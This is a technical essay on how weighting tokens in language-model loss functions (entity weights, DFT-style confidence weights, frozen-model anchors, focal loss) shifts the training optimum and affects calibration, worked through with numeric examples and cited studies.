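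In the treaty example, a risk of 0.2 would reduce "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.4 and raise "an" to 0.36, so "Paris" would stay ahead and the penalty would apply. A risk of 0.5 would reduce "Paris" to 0.25 and raise "an" to 0.45, so there would be no penalty. A risk of 1 always switches the penalty off, because a token with a probability of zero cannot stay first, so the least supported claims get ordinary training. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

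If the penalty always applies to "Paris", the optimal probability is q/(1 + cq). Xu and colleagues multiply the risk by a coefficient, for which they recommend 0.1, and average the penalty over factual tokens only. If a fifth of all tokens are factual and the risk is 0.2, then c is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.1, and the optimum for "Paris" is 0.476 instead of 0.5. This small error makes the model less confident, whereas a weight of 5 on names makes it more confident.

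PRISM raised the average score on three factual benchmarks for all three models Xu and colleagues tested. The gain was 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for Qwen3-4B. The gain for Qwen3-4B may be noise, because the same model scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.5. A variant that kept the factual mask but removed the confidence-dependent part also scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. They did not measure calibration, so we don't know whether the models became less confident in doubtful claims or merely produced different answers.

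### When the context marks the fact

Training can leave facts out of the loss without distorting the model's choice between names and other words. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up in a database by inserting a lookup before each fact in the training text. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the lookup consists of an opening marker, "Napoleon", "Birth Date", a marker that requests the value, the date and a closing marker. The sentence then continues with the date, as in the original text.

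The loss skips the returned date and the closing marker. The request marker in the context shows that what follows is a returned value, and every possible next token there has zero weight. The weight therefore depends only on the context. This requires skipping the closing marker too. If it counted toward the loss, then after a returned "New York" only the closing marker would have any weight, and the model would learn that "City" never follows.

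The loss still covers the choice between naming a place and avoiding a name. If a lookup precedes each city in the treaty example, the marker that opens the lookup has a true probability of 0.7 and "an" has 0.3. Both tokens have a weight of 1, so the loss is minimized at these probabilities. Once the database returns "Paris", the model can copy it, so it never needs a calibrated prediction of the returned value.

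The approach improved factual precision. A model with 382 million parameters wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims had support in a trusted source, compared with 14.0% for a model trained on the same text without lookups. When Zhao and colleagues switched the database off, the figure fell to 12.8%. On T-REx, switching it off reduced the share of correct completions from 58.1% to 38.5%, below the 52.0% of the model trained without lookups. We would expect these drops if the model had learned little about the values that the loss skipped.

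Their evaluation focused on perplexity, factual precision and the removal of facts, not on calibration. For the biographies, they also added 5 to the score of the marker that opens a lookup, which multiplies its odds by about 148. With this change, the model no longer used the probabilities it had learned, even though the training loss was proper.

A large weight on entities can also be harmless if the model being trained predicts something other than the next token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers attached to a language model's internal activations, to estimate the probability that a token the language model has already written belongs to a fabricated entity. They gave entity tokens a weight of 10 because tokens outside entities greatly outnumber those inside.

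The outcome to predict is whether an entity is fabricated, and entity tokens get a weight of 10 either way. If the preceding text makes clear that a token belongs to an entity, the token's weight depends only on that text. So if 40% of such entities are fabricated, the best prediction is still 40%.

The probe sees only the text up to the current token, which creates a small exception. "Apple" might begin a company's name or the phrase "Apple trees". Tokens outside entities always count as not fabricated and have a weight of 1, so "not fabricated" has a lower average weight than "fabricated". If "Apple" begins an entity half of the time, and 40% of those entities are fabricated, the true probability is 20%, but the prediction that minimizes the loss is 36%. This calculation applies mainly early in training, because Obeso and colleagues gradually shift the loss to the highest-scoring token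 in each entity.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest probe reached 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty about meaning. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every probability were too high but the order stayed the same.

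## What happens when tokens are weighted by the model's confidence in them?

If a token's weight rises with the model's confidence in it, the model usually ends up overconfident. It gives common continuations more than their true probability and rare ones less. In Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), where the weight is the model's probability for the target token, the optimum puts all the probability on the most frequent next token.

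Unlike a fixed weight on names, a confidence weight changes as the model learns, so finding the optimum takes an extra step.

### Only log loss is both local and proper

Statisticians call a loss local if it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, the only smooth local losses that are strictly proper are log loss and versions of it multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Bernardo (1979) with this theorem and cite Shuford and colleagues (1966) for an axiomatic characterisation of log loss.

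The proof for next-token prediction starts with a loss f(p) that depends only on p, the probability the model gives the target token. Its expected value is Σ q(x) f(p(x)), where q(x) is token x's true probability and p(x) is the model's. At a minimum, shifting a little probability from one token to another can't lower this sum, so q(x) f′(p(x)) has the same value for every token, where f′ is the slope of f. If the loss is proper, this must hold at p = q, so w(u) = −u f′(u) must take the same value at every token's true probability.

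In the treaty example, w(0.5), w(0.2) and w(0.3) must therefore be equal. A proper loss has to work for every possible q, and with three tokens, any two positive numbers that sum to less than 1 can occur together as probabilities, so they must have the same w. Even 0.9 and 0.8, which can't occur together, must have the same w, because each can occur alongside 0.05. So w is constant, the slope is −w/u, and f is a multiple of log loss plus a constant.

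The function w is also a weight on the log loss. Log loss has a slope of −1/p, and under stop-gradient a weight w(p) changes this to −w(p)/p, which is the slope of f. Training with the weight therefore produces the same updates as training with f, so every non-constant weight on the target confidence is improper. Without stop-gradient, the weighted log loss is itself a local loss, so the theorem still applies. The only exception is a weight that adds the same constant to every token's loss, which has no effect on training.

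The theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. Their probabilities sum to 1, so the weight only has to satisfy w(p) = w(1 − p). The weight p(1 − p) does, and the matching loss, (1 − p)²/2, is half of the Brier score, a strictly proper loss from 1950. If "Paris" followed 70% of the time and "Vienna" the other 30%, this weight would leave the optimum at 0.7 and 0.3.

This no longer holds when there is a third token. In the original treaty example, the same weight moves the optimum to 0.61 for "Paris", 0.03 for "Vienna" and 0.35 for "an". The full Brier score avoids the problem by including the squares of all the predicted probabilities, so it is not local. *InfoSFT* (2026) proposes a rule that gives more weight to tokens in which the model has middling confidence, much as p(1 − p) does. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so the exception for two outcomes doesn't make such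 a rule proper.

### Where training settles

To see where a given weight leads, we can look at what one update does to the scores that go into the softmax. If the target is y, the update raises the score of y in proportion to w(p(y)) (1 − p(y)). It lowers the score of every other token x in proportion to w(p(y)) p(x). Averaged over all continuations of the context, the change in the score of x is proportional to

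q(x) w(p(x)) − W p(x),

where W = Σ q(x′) w(p(x′)) is the average weight. Training can settle only where this is zero for every token:

p(x) = q(x) w(p(x)) / W.

This is the formula for fixed weights, except that p now appears on both sides. If the weight rises with confidence, a more probable token gets a larger weight, which raises its probability further. Focal loss has the opposite feedback because its weight falls with confidence.

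Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of losses that makes the strength of this feedback adjustable:

(1 − p^α)/α.

The slope of these losses is −p^(α−1), which is the slope of log loss multiplied by p^α. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes plain log loss. At α = 1, it is one minus the model's confidence in the target token. Li and colleagues call DFT "essentially equivalent" to this case, and the updates are identical when stop-gradient is applied to DFT's weight.

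For α below 1, substituting w = p^α into the formula gives

p(x) proportional to q(x)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the optimum is proportional to the squares of the true probabilities. In the treaty example the squares are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives 0.66, 0.11 and 0.24.

| α | "Paris" | "Vienna" | "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
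| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 (DFT) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When α is below 1, the distortion is equivalent to dividing the correct scores by 1 − α before the softmax. It preserves the order of the tokens by probability. If a model had reached the optimum, we could recover q by raising each probability to the power 1 − α and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

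At α = 1 the expected loss is 1 − Σ q(x) p(x). This is linear in the probabilities, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token with the largest q. Training therefore moves even a model with p = q away from that point. In the treaty example, the average update to such a model changes its three scores in the proportions +0.060, −0.036 and −0.024. At the optimum, "Vienna" and "an" both have a probability of zero, and no rescaling can recover the difference between their values of q.

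The most frequent token may take a long time to dominate the model's predictions, because its updates also depend on the probability the model already assigns it. Suppose the model starts with 0.98 on "Vienna" and 0.01 on each of the other two tokens, including "Paris", the most frequent. Plain log loss would raise the score of "Paris" in proportion to q − p, which is 0.49. DFT would raise it in proportion to 0.003, more than 160 times less.

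When α is above 1, the most frequent token may never become the model's top prediction. With α = 2, a model that starts with 0.1 on "Paris", 0.8 on "Vienna" and 0.1 on "an" eventually puts all its probability on "Vienna", which is right 20% of the time. The same can happen with any token that can follow the context, if its initial probability is high enough. Li and colleagues used values of α as high as 10. At that value, a target with a confidence of 0.5 has a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.60 for one at 0.95, so training mainly reinforces tokens that already have a high probability.

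### The case for confidence weights

Wu and colleagues derived DFT from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text it generates. They rewrote the log-loss update as an average over responses sampled from the model. In this form, a sample earns a reward only if it matches the training example, and the reward is multiplied by 1/p. They argue that this factor makes training unstable and leads to overfitting, because the reward becomes very large when the model gives the example a very low probability. Multiplying the loss by p cancels the factor, so every match earns a reward of 1. They apply the weight to each token separately, because weights for whole responses can be numerically unstable.

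The factor 1/p also makes log loss proper. In the treaty example, the target is "Paris" 50% of the time, "an" 30% and "Vienna" 20%. If the model's probabilities p equal these frequencies q, a match earns 2 for "Paris", 3.33 for "an" and 5 for "Vienna". Each choice then earns 1 on average, so shifting probability between them gains nothing. With a flat reward of 1 for a match, "Paris" earns 0.5 on average, "an" 0.3 and "Vienna" 0.2, so the best strategy is to choose "Paris" every time.

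Enormous rewards are also a less serious concern than they sound, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't sample tokens from the model, and the chance of sampling an unlikely target cancels its large reward. If the model gives the target probability p, the log-loss update to the target's score is proportional to 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Unlikely targets still produce the largest updates, which is a problem if many of them are mistakes.

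Li and colleagues argue for confidence weights on the grounds that a strong pretrained model has already learned a lot about some subjects, so the targets to which it assigns low probability there are mostly noise. As a rough measure of this prior learning, they used the model's average confidence in the target tokens before fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.81 on mathematics, about 0.5 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on puzzles that involve reading letters drawn with text characters. The loss 1 − p beat log loss on mathematics, roughly tied with it on medicine and failed on the puzzles, where the model's initial predictions were of little use.

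Their theoretical analysis compares losses by how quickly they raise the chance that a token sampled from the model matches the true one. In the treaty example, that chance is 0.38 for a model with p = q and 0.50 for one that always predicts "Paris". So the measure rewards overconfidence, and a loss can score well on it while making the model's probabilities worse.

DFT has the same optimum as log loss where only one token can follow, because the true distribution puts all its probability on that token. Many steps of a calculation allow only one token, which may be one reason why DFT suits mathematics. The optima differ where a text can continue in several ways. If 10% of the training solutions make the same slip, a model at log loss's optimum makes it 10% of the time, and a model at DFT's optimum never does. But the DFT model also never writes "an undisclosed location", a legitimate continuation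 that occurs 30% of the time.

### Weights from a frozen model

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, analyse DFT as a series of rounds. In each round, the weights stay fixed at the model's current probabilities while the model moves to the optimum for those weights. As with any fixed weights, this optimum is proportional to the product of weight and frequency. If p₀ is the starting model, the model after k rounds is therefore

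pₖ(x) proportional to p₀(x) q(x)^k.

The odds of "Paris" against "Vienna" grow by a factor of 2.5 in every round. For a model that starts with p = q, the rounds look like this:

| Rounds | "Paris" | "Vienna" | "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In their first proposition, Hu and colleagues prove that the model ends up putting all its probability on the most frequent token, as long as no other token ties with it and the starting model gives it some probability. If "Paris" is the most frequent token but the model starts with 0.98 on "Vienna" and 0.01 on "Paris", "Paris" takes six rounds to overtake "Vienna". A single training step covers only a small part of a round, so a short run may stop well before one token has all the probability.

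Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, observed this feedback in Llama 2 7B, which they fine-tuned with DFT on 10,000 medical questions. They sorted the tokens in the responses to 64 held-out questions into five groups by the probability the model gave them before fine-tuning. During training, the median probability rose to nearly 1 in the groups that started highest and fell towards zero in those that started lowest. Every token was the one that actually came next in its response, so in the lowest groups the model was becoming more confident that the actual next token would not appear. Plain fine-tuning had a similar but weaker effect.

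Their remedy, PriFT, takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. In the simplest version, PriFT-prob, a token's weight is the probability b(x) that the frozen copy gives it. This weight doesn't depend on the model in training, so the optimum follows directly:

p(x) = q(x) b(x) / Σ q(x′) b(x′).

This is Hu and colleagues' second proposition. The optimum no longer moves during training, so the probabilities don't collapse onto one token. But they are still wrong unless the frozen model gives every possible next token the same probability. If the frozen model is perfectly calibrated, with b = q, the optimum is 0.66, 0.11 and 0.24, the same as after one round of DFT. The same evidence in effect enters twice, once through the data and once through the weights.

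If the frozen model is wrong, its errors carry over to the trained model. Suppose the frozen model gives 0.2 to "Paris", 0.6 to "Vienna" and 0.2 to "an". The optimum is then 0.36, 0.43 and 0.21, so "Vienna" ranks first even though it is the next token only 20% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also found that taking the token weights from a copy of the model frozen partway through fine-tuning doesn't work as well. Accuracy fell substantially when the copy had been trained with DFT on just 2,000 examples. With more DFT on the copy, the results became worse than with weights from the current model. The formula suggests that one reason is that a copy that has been through two rounds of DFT is already too sharp, and taking the weights from it multiplies its probabilities by q once more.

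In Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), Hu and colleagues give the frozen model information that the model in training never receives. For maths problems, they give it the correct final answer before it assigns probabilities to the steps of the solution. For programming tasks, they give it hints, such as the type of algorithm, because the full reference program would contain the tokens being scored.

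By Bayes' rule, a token's weight equals the frozen model's ordinary probability for it multiplied by the factor by which the token changes the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a solution can continue with either of two tokens, each with probability 0.5 in both the data and the frozen model. If the correct answer is three times as likely after the first token as after the second, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the probabilities that minimize the weighted loss are also 0.75 and 0.25. This shift may well help the model solve problems, but it puts the first token's probability 25 percentage points above its frequency in the data.

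### Anchors and changing exponents

Other methods keep DFT's idea but are designed to limit its side effects. The table shows where each method settles in the treaty example if the model starts with p = q and, for methods that use a frozen model, b = q.

| Method | Weight on the log loss | "Paris", "Vienna", "an" | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | p | 1, 0, 0 | All probability goes to the most frequent token |
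| PriFT-prob | b | 0.66, 0.11, 0.24 | Towards tokens the frozen model favours |
| SPFT | b, given the correct answer | Depends on the answer | Towards tokens that make the answer likelier |
| ASFT, λ = 0.05 | p, plus a penalty for moving away from b | 0.90, 0.03, 0.07 | Towards the most frequent token, held back by b |
| TALR, τ = 2 | p^0.5, but at least 0.01 | 0.66, 0.11, 0.24 | Towards frequent tokens |
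| TALR, τ = 0.5 | p², but at least 0.01 | 0.99, 0.00, 0.01 | Towards whichever token the model already favours |
| DEFT | p to the power Σ p(x)² | 0.66, 0.11, 0.24 | Towards frequent tokens, sometimes to certainty |

Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) adds a penalty to DFT. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that DFT drifts because the model concentrates on an ever smaller part of the training data. Their penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the original model to the one in training. Apart from a constant, this is λ times the log loss on tokens drawn from the original model. The optimum is

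p(x) = λ b(x) / (λ + S − q(x)), where S = Σ q(x′) p(x′).

No token that the original model gave a nonzero probability can fall to zero, because the penalty would be infinite. But Zhu and colleagues use λ = 0.05, which is too weak to stop most of the sharpening. Even with λ = 1, the optimal probabilities would be 0.56, 0.17 and 0.27.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using ASFT to fine-tune a model with 744 billion parameters, with a penalty strength of 0.1. With the standard penalty, that strength would put the optimum at 0.83, 0.06 and 0.12. The Palmyra developers instead estimate the divergence using only the target tokens, which changes the optimum to about 0.75, 0.09 and 0.16. Both calculations assume that the original model matches the fine-tuning data. If it doesn't, the penalty also pulls the fine-tuned model towards the original model's errors.

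Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) weights each token's loss by p^(1/τ), so 1/τ plays the role of α. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes TALR as a baseline, averages the loss over each response in the batch and sets τ at each step to the median of those averages. The exponent is above 1 whenever that median is below 1, which corresponds to a typical target confidence above 0.37. This may be true from the start on familiar material. As training lowers the loss, τ falls and the exponent rises, which makes the sharpening stronger.

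A minimum weight of 0.01 keeps the probabilities of unlikely tokens from falling to zero, but it doesn't prevent lock-in. If τ stays at 0.5, a model that starts with probabilities of 0.8 for "Vienna", 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "an" settles at 0.96, 0.03 and 0.02. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a version of TALR that has no minimum and divides each weight by the sum of the weights. This division barely affects the optimum, like other rescaling across a large batch. The survey also warns that aggressive weighting can collapse a model's distribution, leaving too little variety for exploration in later reinforcement learning.

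Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT) sets the exponent separately for each context. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set it to α = Σ p(x)², the sum of the squared predicted probabilities, and treat it as a constant when computing gradients (stop-gradient). α is close to 0 when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and close to 1 when it is nearly certain. They wanted training to resemble log loss on unfamiliar material and DFT on familiar material.

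Within a context, α is the same for every token, so the earlier formula still applies, but α now depends on the probabilities the formula gives. In the treaty example, 0.66, 0.11 and 0.24 is a consistent solution, because the squares of these probabilities sum to 0.5, and the formula gives the same probabilities when α = 0.5. But a model that starts with 0.9 on "Paris", 0.03 on "Vienna" and 0.07 on "an" has an α of 0.82, and it keeps sharpening until "Paris" has all the probability. If only two tokens can follow, and one follows more than about 61% of the time, that token ends up with all the probability from any starting point. During training on mathematics, Wang and colleagues saw the average α of Llama 3.1 8B rise from 0.65 to about 0.95.

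Their paper contains a theorem that, for any fixed α, the expected value of (1 − p^α)/α is lowest at the true distribution. If correct, this would make the loss proper. The treaty example contradicts the theorem at α = 1, where certainty about "Paris" has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. The proof in the appendix is for a different loss, which rescales p^α and adds the sum of p(x)^(1+α) over all tokens. At α = 1 that loss is the Brier score, which is proper. DEFT trains without the added sum, so the proof doesn't apply to its loss.

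The same authors also tested a version whose exponent depends only on the target confidence:

α = (1 − √(1 − p)) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

This weight is improper by the locality theorem, but p^α is at least 0.88 at every confidence, so it stays close to a constant. In the treaty example, the optimum is 0.495 for "Paris", 0.204 for "Vienna" and 0.301 for "an". This is slightly underconfident in "Paris" but within half a percentage point of the truth for every token. Such a small change in the weights doesn't obviously explain the large gains over log loss reported for this version on mathematics.

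## Why can focal loss improve calibration although it is improper?

Focal loss multiplies each token's log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. A model that minimizes this loss is usually underconfident. Large networks trained for many passes over the same data tend to be overconfident on new data, and in several experiments with image classifiers the two errors largely cancelled.

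### The optimum of focal loss

Suppose only two tokens can follow a context, and one of them follows 80% of the time. If the model gives that token a probability of p, the average focal loss with γ = 2 is

−0.8 (1 − p)² ln p − 0.2 p² ln(1 − p).

This is lowest when p is about 0.63. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) uses the same example and notes that the optimum can be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on γ. Focal loss also makes near-certain predictions underconfident. With γ = 2, the optimal prediction for a true probability of 0.98 is 0.81.

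The result is slightly different under stop-gradient. Each token's probability is then proportional to its frequency times its weight, so with two tokens the predicted odds p/(1 − p) equal the true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + γ). The true odds here are 4 to 1, so with γ = 2 the predicted odds are the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, and p is about 0.61.

Without stop-gradient, the slope of focal loss also includes the change in the weight itself. It equals the slope of log loss multiplied by

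φ(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p,

so φ is the effective weight on each token. At the optimum, q(x) φ(p(x)) / p(x) has the same value for every token that can come next. Solving for q gives

q(x) = [p(x)/φ(p(x))] / Σ [p(x′)/φ(p(x′))], where the sum runs over all tokens x′.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues derived this map in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020). It recovers the true probabilities from the optimum of focal loss without further data or training. In the two-token example, the model's probabilities are 0.627 and 0.373, and their effective weights are 0.358 and 0.853. Dividing each probability by its weight gives 1.75 and 0.44, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2.

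Charoenphakdee and colleagues also proved that focal loss is strictly proper only at γ = 0, where it is plain log loss. The optimum keeps the tokens in the right order for any γ, so accuracy does not suffer. In the treaty example, the loss without stop-gradient has these optima:

| γ | "Paris" | "Vienna" | "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
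| 3 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The optimum is correct if only one token can follow, or if all the tokens that can follow are equally likely.

Focal loss can also produce overconfidence. As p rises, the effective weight φ starts at 1, rises to a peak and then falls to 0, whereas (1 − p)^γ falls throughout. With γ = 1, φ peaks at a probability of 0.135 and is back at 1 at 0.37. If even the top-ranked token's probability is below the peak, more probable tokens have larger effective weights and gain probability.

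For example, suppose one token follows a context 10% of the time and 900 others follow 0.1% of the time each. With γ = 1, the optimal probability for the first token is about 0.111, which is overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the optimum is always underconfident when its top probability is between 0.5 and 1, and found overconfidence mainly with many classes and small γ. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so overconfidence can arise wherever a text could continue in very many ways. Under stop-gradient, the weight is (1 − p)^γ alone, so this overconfidence disappears and the optimum for the same token is 0.092.

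### Better-calibrated classifiers

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) reported in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that focal loss gave much better calibration than log loss. They trained four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small pictures, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. They trained one kind on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. They also trained two text classifiers, one to sort newsgroup posts by topic and one to label film reviews as positive or negative.

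The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on test data for some of these networks, in percent.

| Data and network | Log loss | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 21.0 | 14.2 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Newsgroup posts | 17.9 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 8.7 |
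| Film reviews | 7.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 16.1 |

Focal loss barely changed accuracy on images. For instance, the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 had an error rate of 23.3% with log loss and 22.8% with focal loss at γ = 3. However, the newsgroup classifier's error rate rose from 26.7% to 29.3%.

Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, measured the released image networks again with a different split of the data and got similar figures. For the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, ECE was 18.1% with log loss and 5.0% with focal loss (γ = 3). This confirms the measurements but does not independently replicate the training.

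Mukhoti and colleagues looked for the cause of miscalibration by tracking a ResNet-50 through 350 training passes over CIFAR-10. After pass 150, log loss and ECE on the test images started to rise. The rise in log loss came entirely from misclassified images, on which the network was growing more confident. By pass 300, the network classified every training image correctly, but training kept raising its confidence in the correct labels because log loss can fall further until confidence reaches 1.

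Focal loss weakens this push. With γ = 3, the effective weight at a target confidence of 0.9 is about 0.004, so the update is about 250 times smaller than with log loss. The networks trained with focal loss ended up with smaller last-layer weights and lower confidence in both correct and incorrect answers.

Mukhoti and colleagues tried early stopping with log loss, keeping the network from the epoch with the best ECE on held-out images. This improved calibration, but the error rate was significantly higher than at the end of training.

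They also gave a mathematical reason to expect less confidence. When γ is at least 1, (1 − p)^γ is at least 1 − γp. Substituting this into the average loss shows that focal loss is an upper bound on the log loss minus γ times the entropy of the predicted distribution, an objective that rewards spreading probability out. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that this argument explains underconfidence but not the cases where the optimum is overconfident.

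In a footnote, Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss is improper in general, but say its minimum is still correct if the true distribution puts all its probability on one class, as they assume it does for most classification tasks. On a training set where every image appears once with one label, focal loss and cross-entropy are both lowest when the network gives that label probability 1. The difference in calibration must therefore come from how close training gets to that minimum and from how the network generalises.

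This defence doesn't extend to next-token prediction. The same context recurs with different next tokens, so a model has to learn how likely each one is, and focal loss distorts those estimates.

### How the two errors cancel

Komisarenko and Kull explain the improvement by splitting focal loss into a recovery map, which turns a model's probabilities p into corrected probabilities, and a proper loss applied to the corrected probabilities. Training with focal loss is therefore equivalent to adding the map as a fixed last layer and training with the proper loss, because both give exactly the same loss and updates.

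The model is used without that last layer. In the two-token example, the complete system would predict 0.8, but the model alone predicts 0.63. If overfitting has made the model too confident on new data, leaving out the layer can bring its predictions close to the right level.

With two classes, the missing layer is nearly the same as temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Komisarenko and Kull found that the recovery map matches temperature scaling to within 0.001 in probability if

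1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85.

With two classes, the match is exact under stop-gradient, with 1/T = 1 + γ, because raising the odds to a power is the same as multiplying the difference between the two scores by that power. With three classes, the best-matching 1/T still grows almost linearly with γ, but the error reaches 8 percentage points at large γ.

The map's similarity to temperature scaling must fail for a large vocabulary. Temperature scaling with T below 1 never lowers the top probability, but in the example with 901 possible tokens, the map lowers it from 0.111 to 0.1. This contradicts Komisarenko and Kull's proposition that the map never lowers the top probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues had already proved that it can.

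Networks trained with log loss typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to be calibrated on new data. If the recovery map in Komisarenko and Kull's explanation corresponds to a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5 for common values of γ, the product of the two temperatures is about 1. As a rough prediction, a network trained with focal loss should then need almost no correction.

Their own measurements show how the required temperature changes with γ. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers five times on each of three image datasets and chose the T that gave the lowest ECE on held-out images:

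| γ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

As γ grows, the networks go from overconfident to underconfident. The change happens between γ = 1 and γ = 3 on all three datasets, but much closer to 3 on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. So no single value of γ removes the overconfidence on every dataset without making some networks underconfident.

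Too large a γ can make a classifier underconfident. The film-review classifier of Mukhoti and colleagues was badly underconfident at γ = 3, and its ECE was more than twice as high as with log loss. With log loss it needed a T of 1.8. Multiplying this by the temperatures from the two-class formula gives predictions of 1.0, 0.65 and 0.49 for γ = 1, 2 and 3, and the measured values were 1.6, 1.0 and 0.5. The prediction is accurate for γ = 3 but overstates the effect of smaller γ, perhaps because training did not reach the optimum.

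If focal loss works by offsetting overfitting, it should help more when a network is large or its training data is scarce. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of different depths. ECE was lowest at γ = 0 for an 8-layer network, γ = 1 for 20 layers and γ = 2 for 110 layers. When they trained the 110-layer network on only a tenth of the images, the best γ rose to 3.

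The recovery map showed the reverse pattern: it greatly improved calibration on a larger set of photographs of house numbers and made it worse on CIFAR-10. The map should correct the underconfidence of a network at the optimum of focal loss, but it should make the network overconfident if overfitting has already cancelled that underconfidence. Without the map, networks trained with focal loss were less well calibrated than those trained with log loss on the house numbers and on most of 30 additional datasets. On those additional datasets, the map brought ECE back to about the level of log loss.

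A simulation with known probabilities separates the two errors more clearly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues generated points on a line, each belonging to one of three classes, and trained small networks to predict the class. The network trained with log loss learned the true probabilities. The networks trained with focal loss, at γ = 1 and γ = 5, picked the right class just as often but were underconfident. Adjusting the temperature still left a large error, but the recovery map removed nearly all of it.

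Even when ECE falls to almost zero, overconfidence from overfitting and underconfidence from focal loss need not cancel for each prediction. In the study by Mukhoti and colleagues, overfitting mainly caused overconfidence in wrong answers, while focal loss lowered confidence in right answers too. Because ECE averages within bins, it can be low even when some predictions are overconfident and others are underconfident.

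### Proper losses can also calibrate badly

Properness concerns which predictions minimise a loss on the training distribution. It doesn't determine how a finite network behaves on new data, so two proper losses can give very different results. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained their networks with the Brier score, which is strictly proper, like log loss. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE was 6.5% with the Brier score, 5.1% with focal loss and 17.5% with log loss.

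*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) seems to show the reverse of the focal loss result, with a proper loss making calibration worse. It adds a fixed penalty to the log loss or the Brier score whenever the model's top-ranked class is wrong. The total is still strictly proper because the true probabilities minimise the expected original score, and they also minimise the expected penalty by ranking the most frequent class first.

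In four deliberately difficult image tasks with ten classes, average ECE rose from 0.194 with the plain Brier score to 0.248 with a very large penalty. But Ahmadian trained every network with plain log loss and used the penalised score only to choose which saved version of each network to keep. With a large penalty, this choice depends almost entirely on the number of errors, so it favours later, more accurate versions even if they are more overconfident.

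The study shows that a strictly proper score can rate the worse calibrated of two imperfect models as better. It is not evidence that training on a proper loss with this penalty harms calibration. The penalty would hardly affect ordinary training, because its slope is zero except where the top-ranked class changes.

### Does this carry over to language models?

Pretraining makes about one pass over most of its data, so the model is usually predicting tokens in passages it has not trained on before. Its training loss is therefore close to its loss on new text, and it develops little of the overconfidence that builds up over hundreds of passes through CIFAR-10. This fits the evidence Nakkiran and colleagues cite that base models are typically calibrated on the next token.

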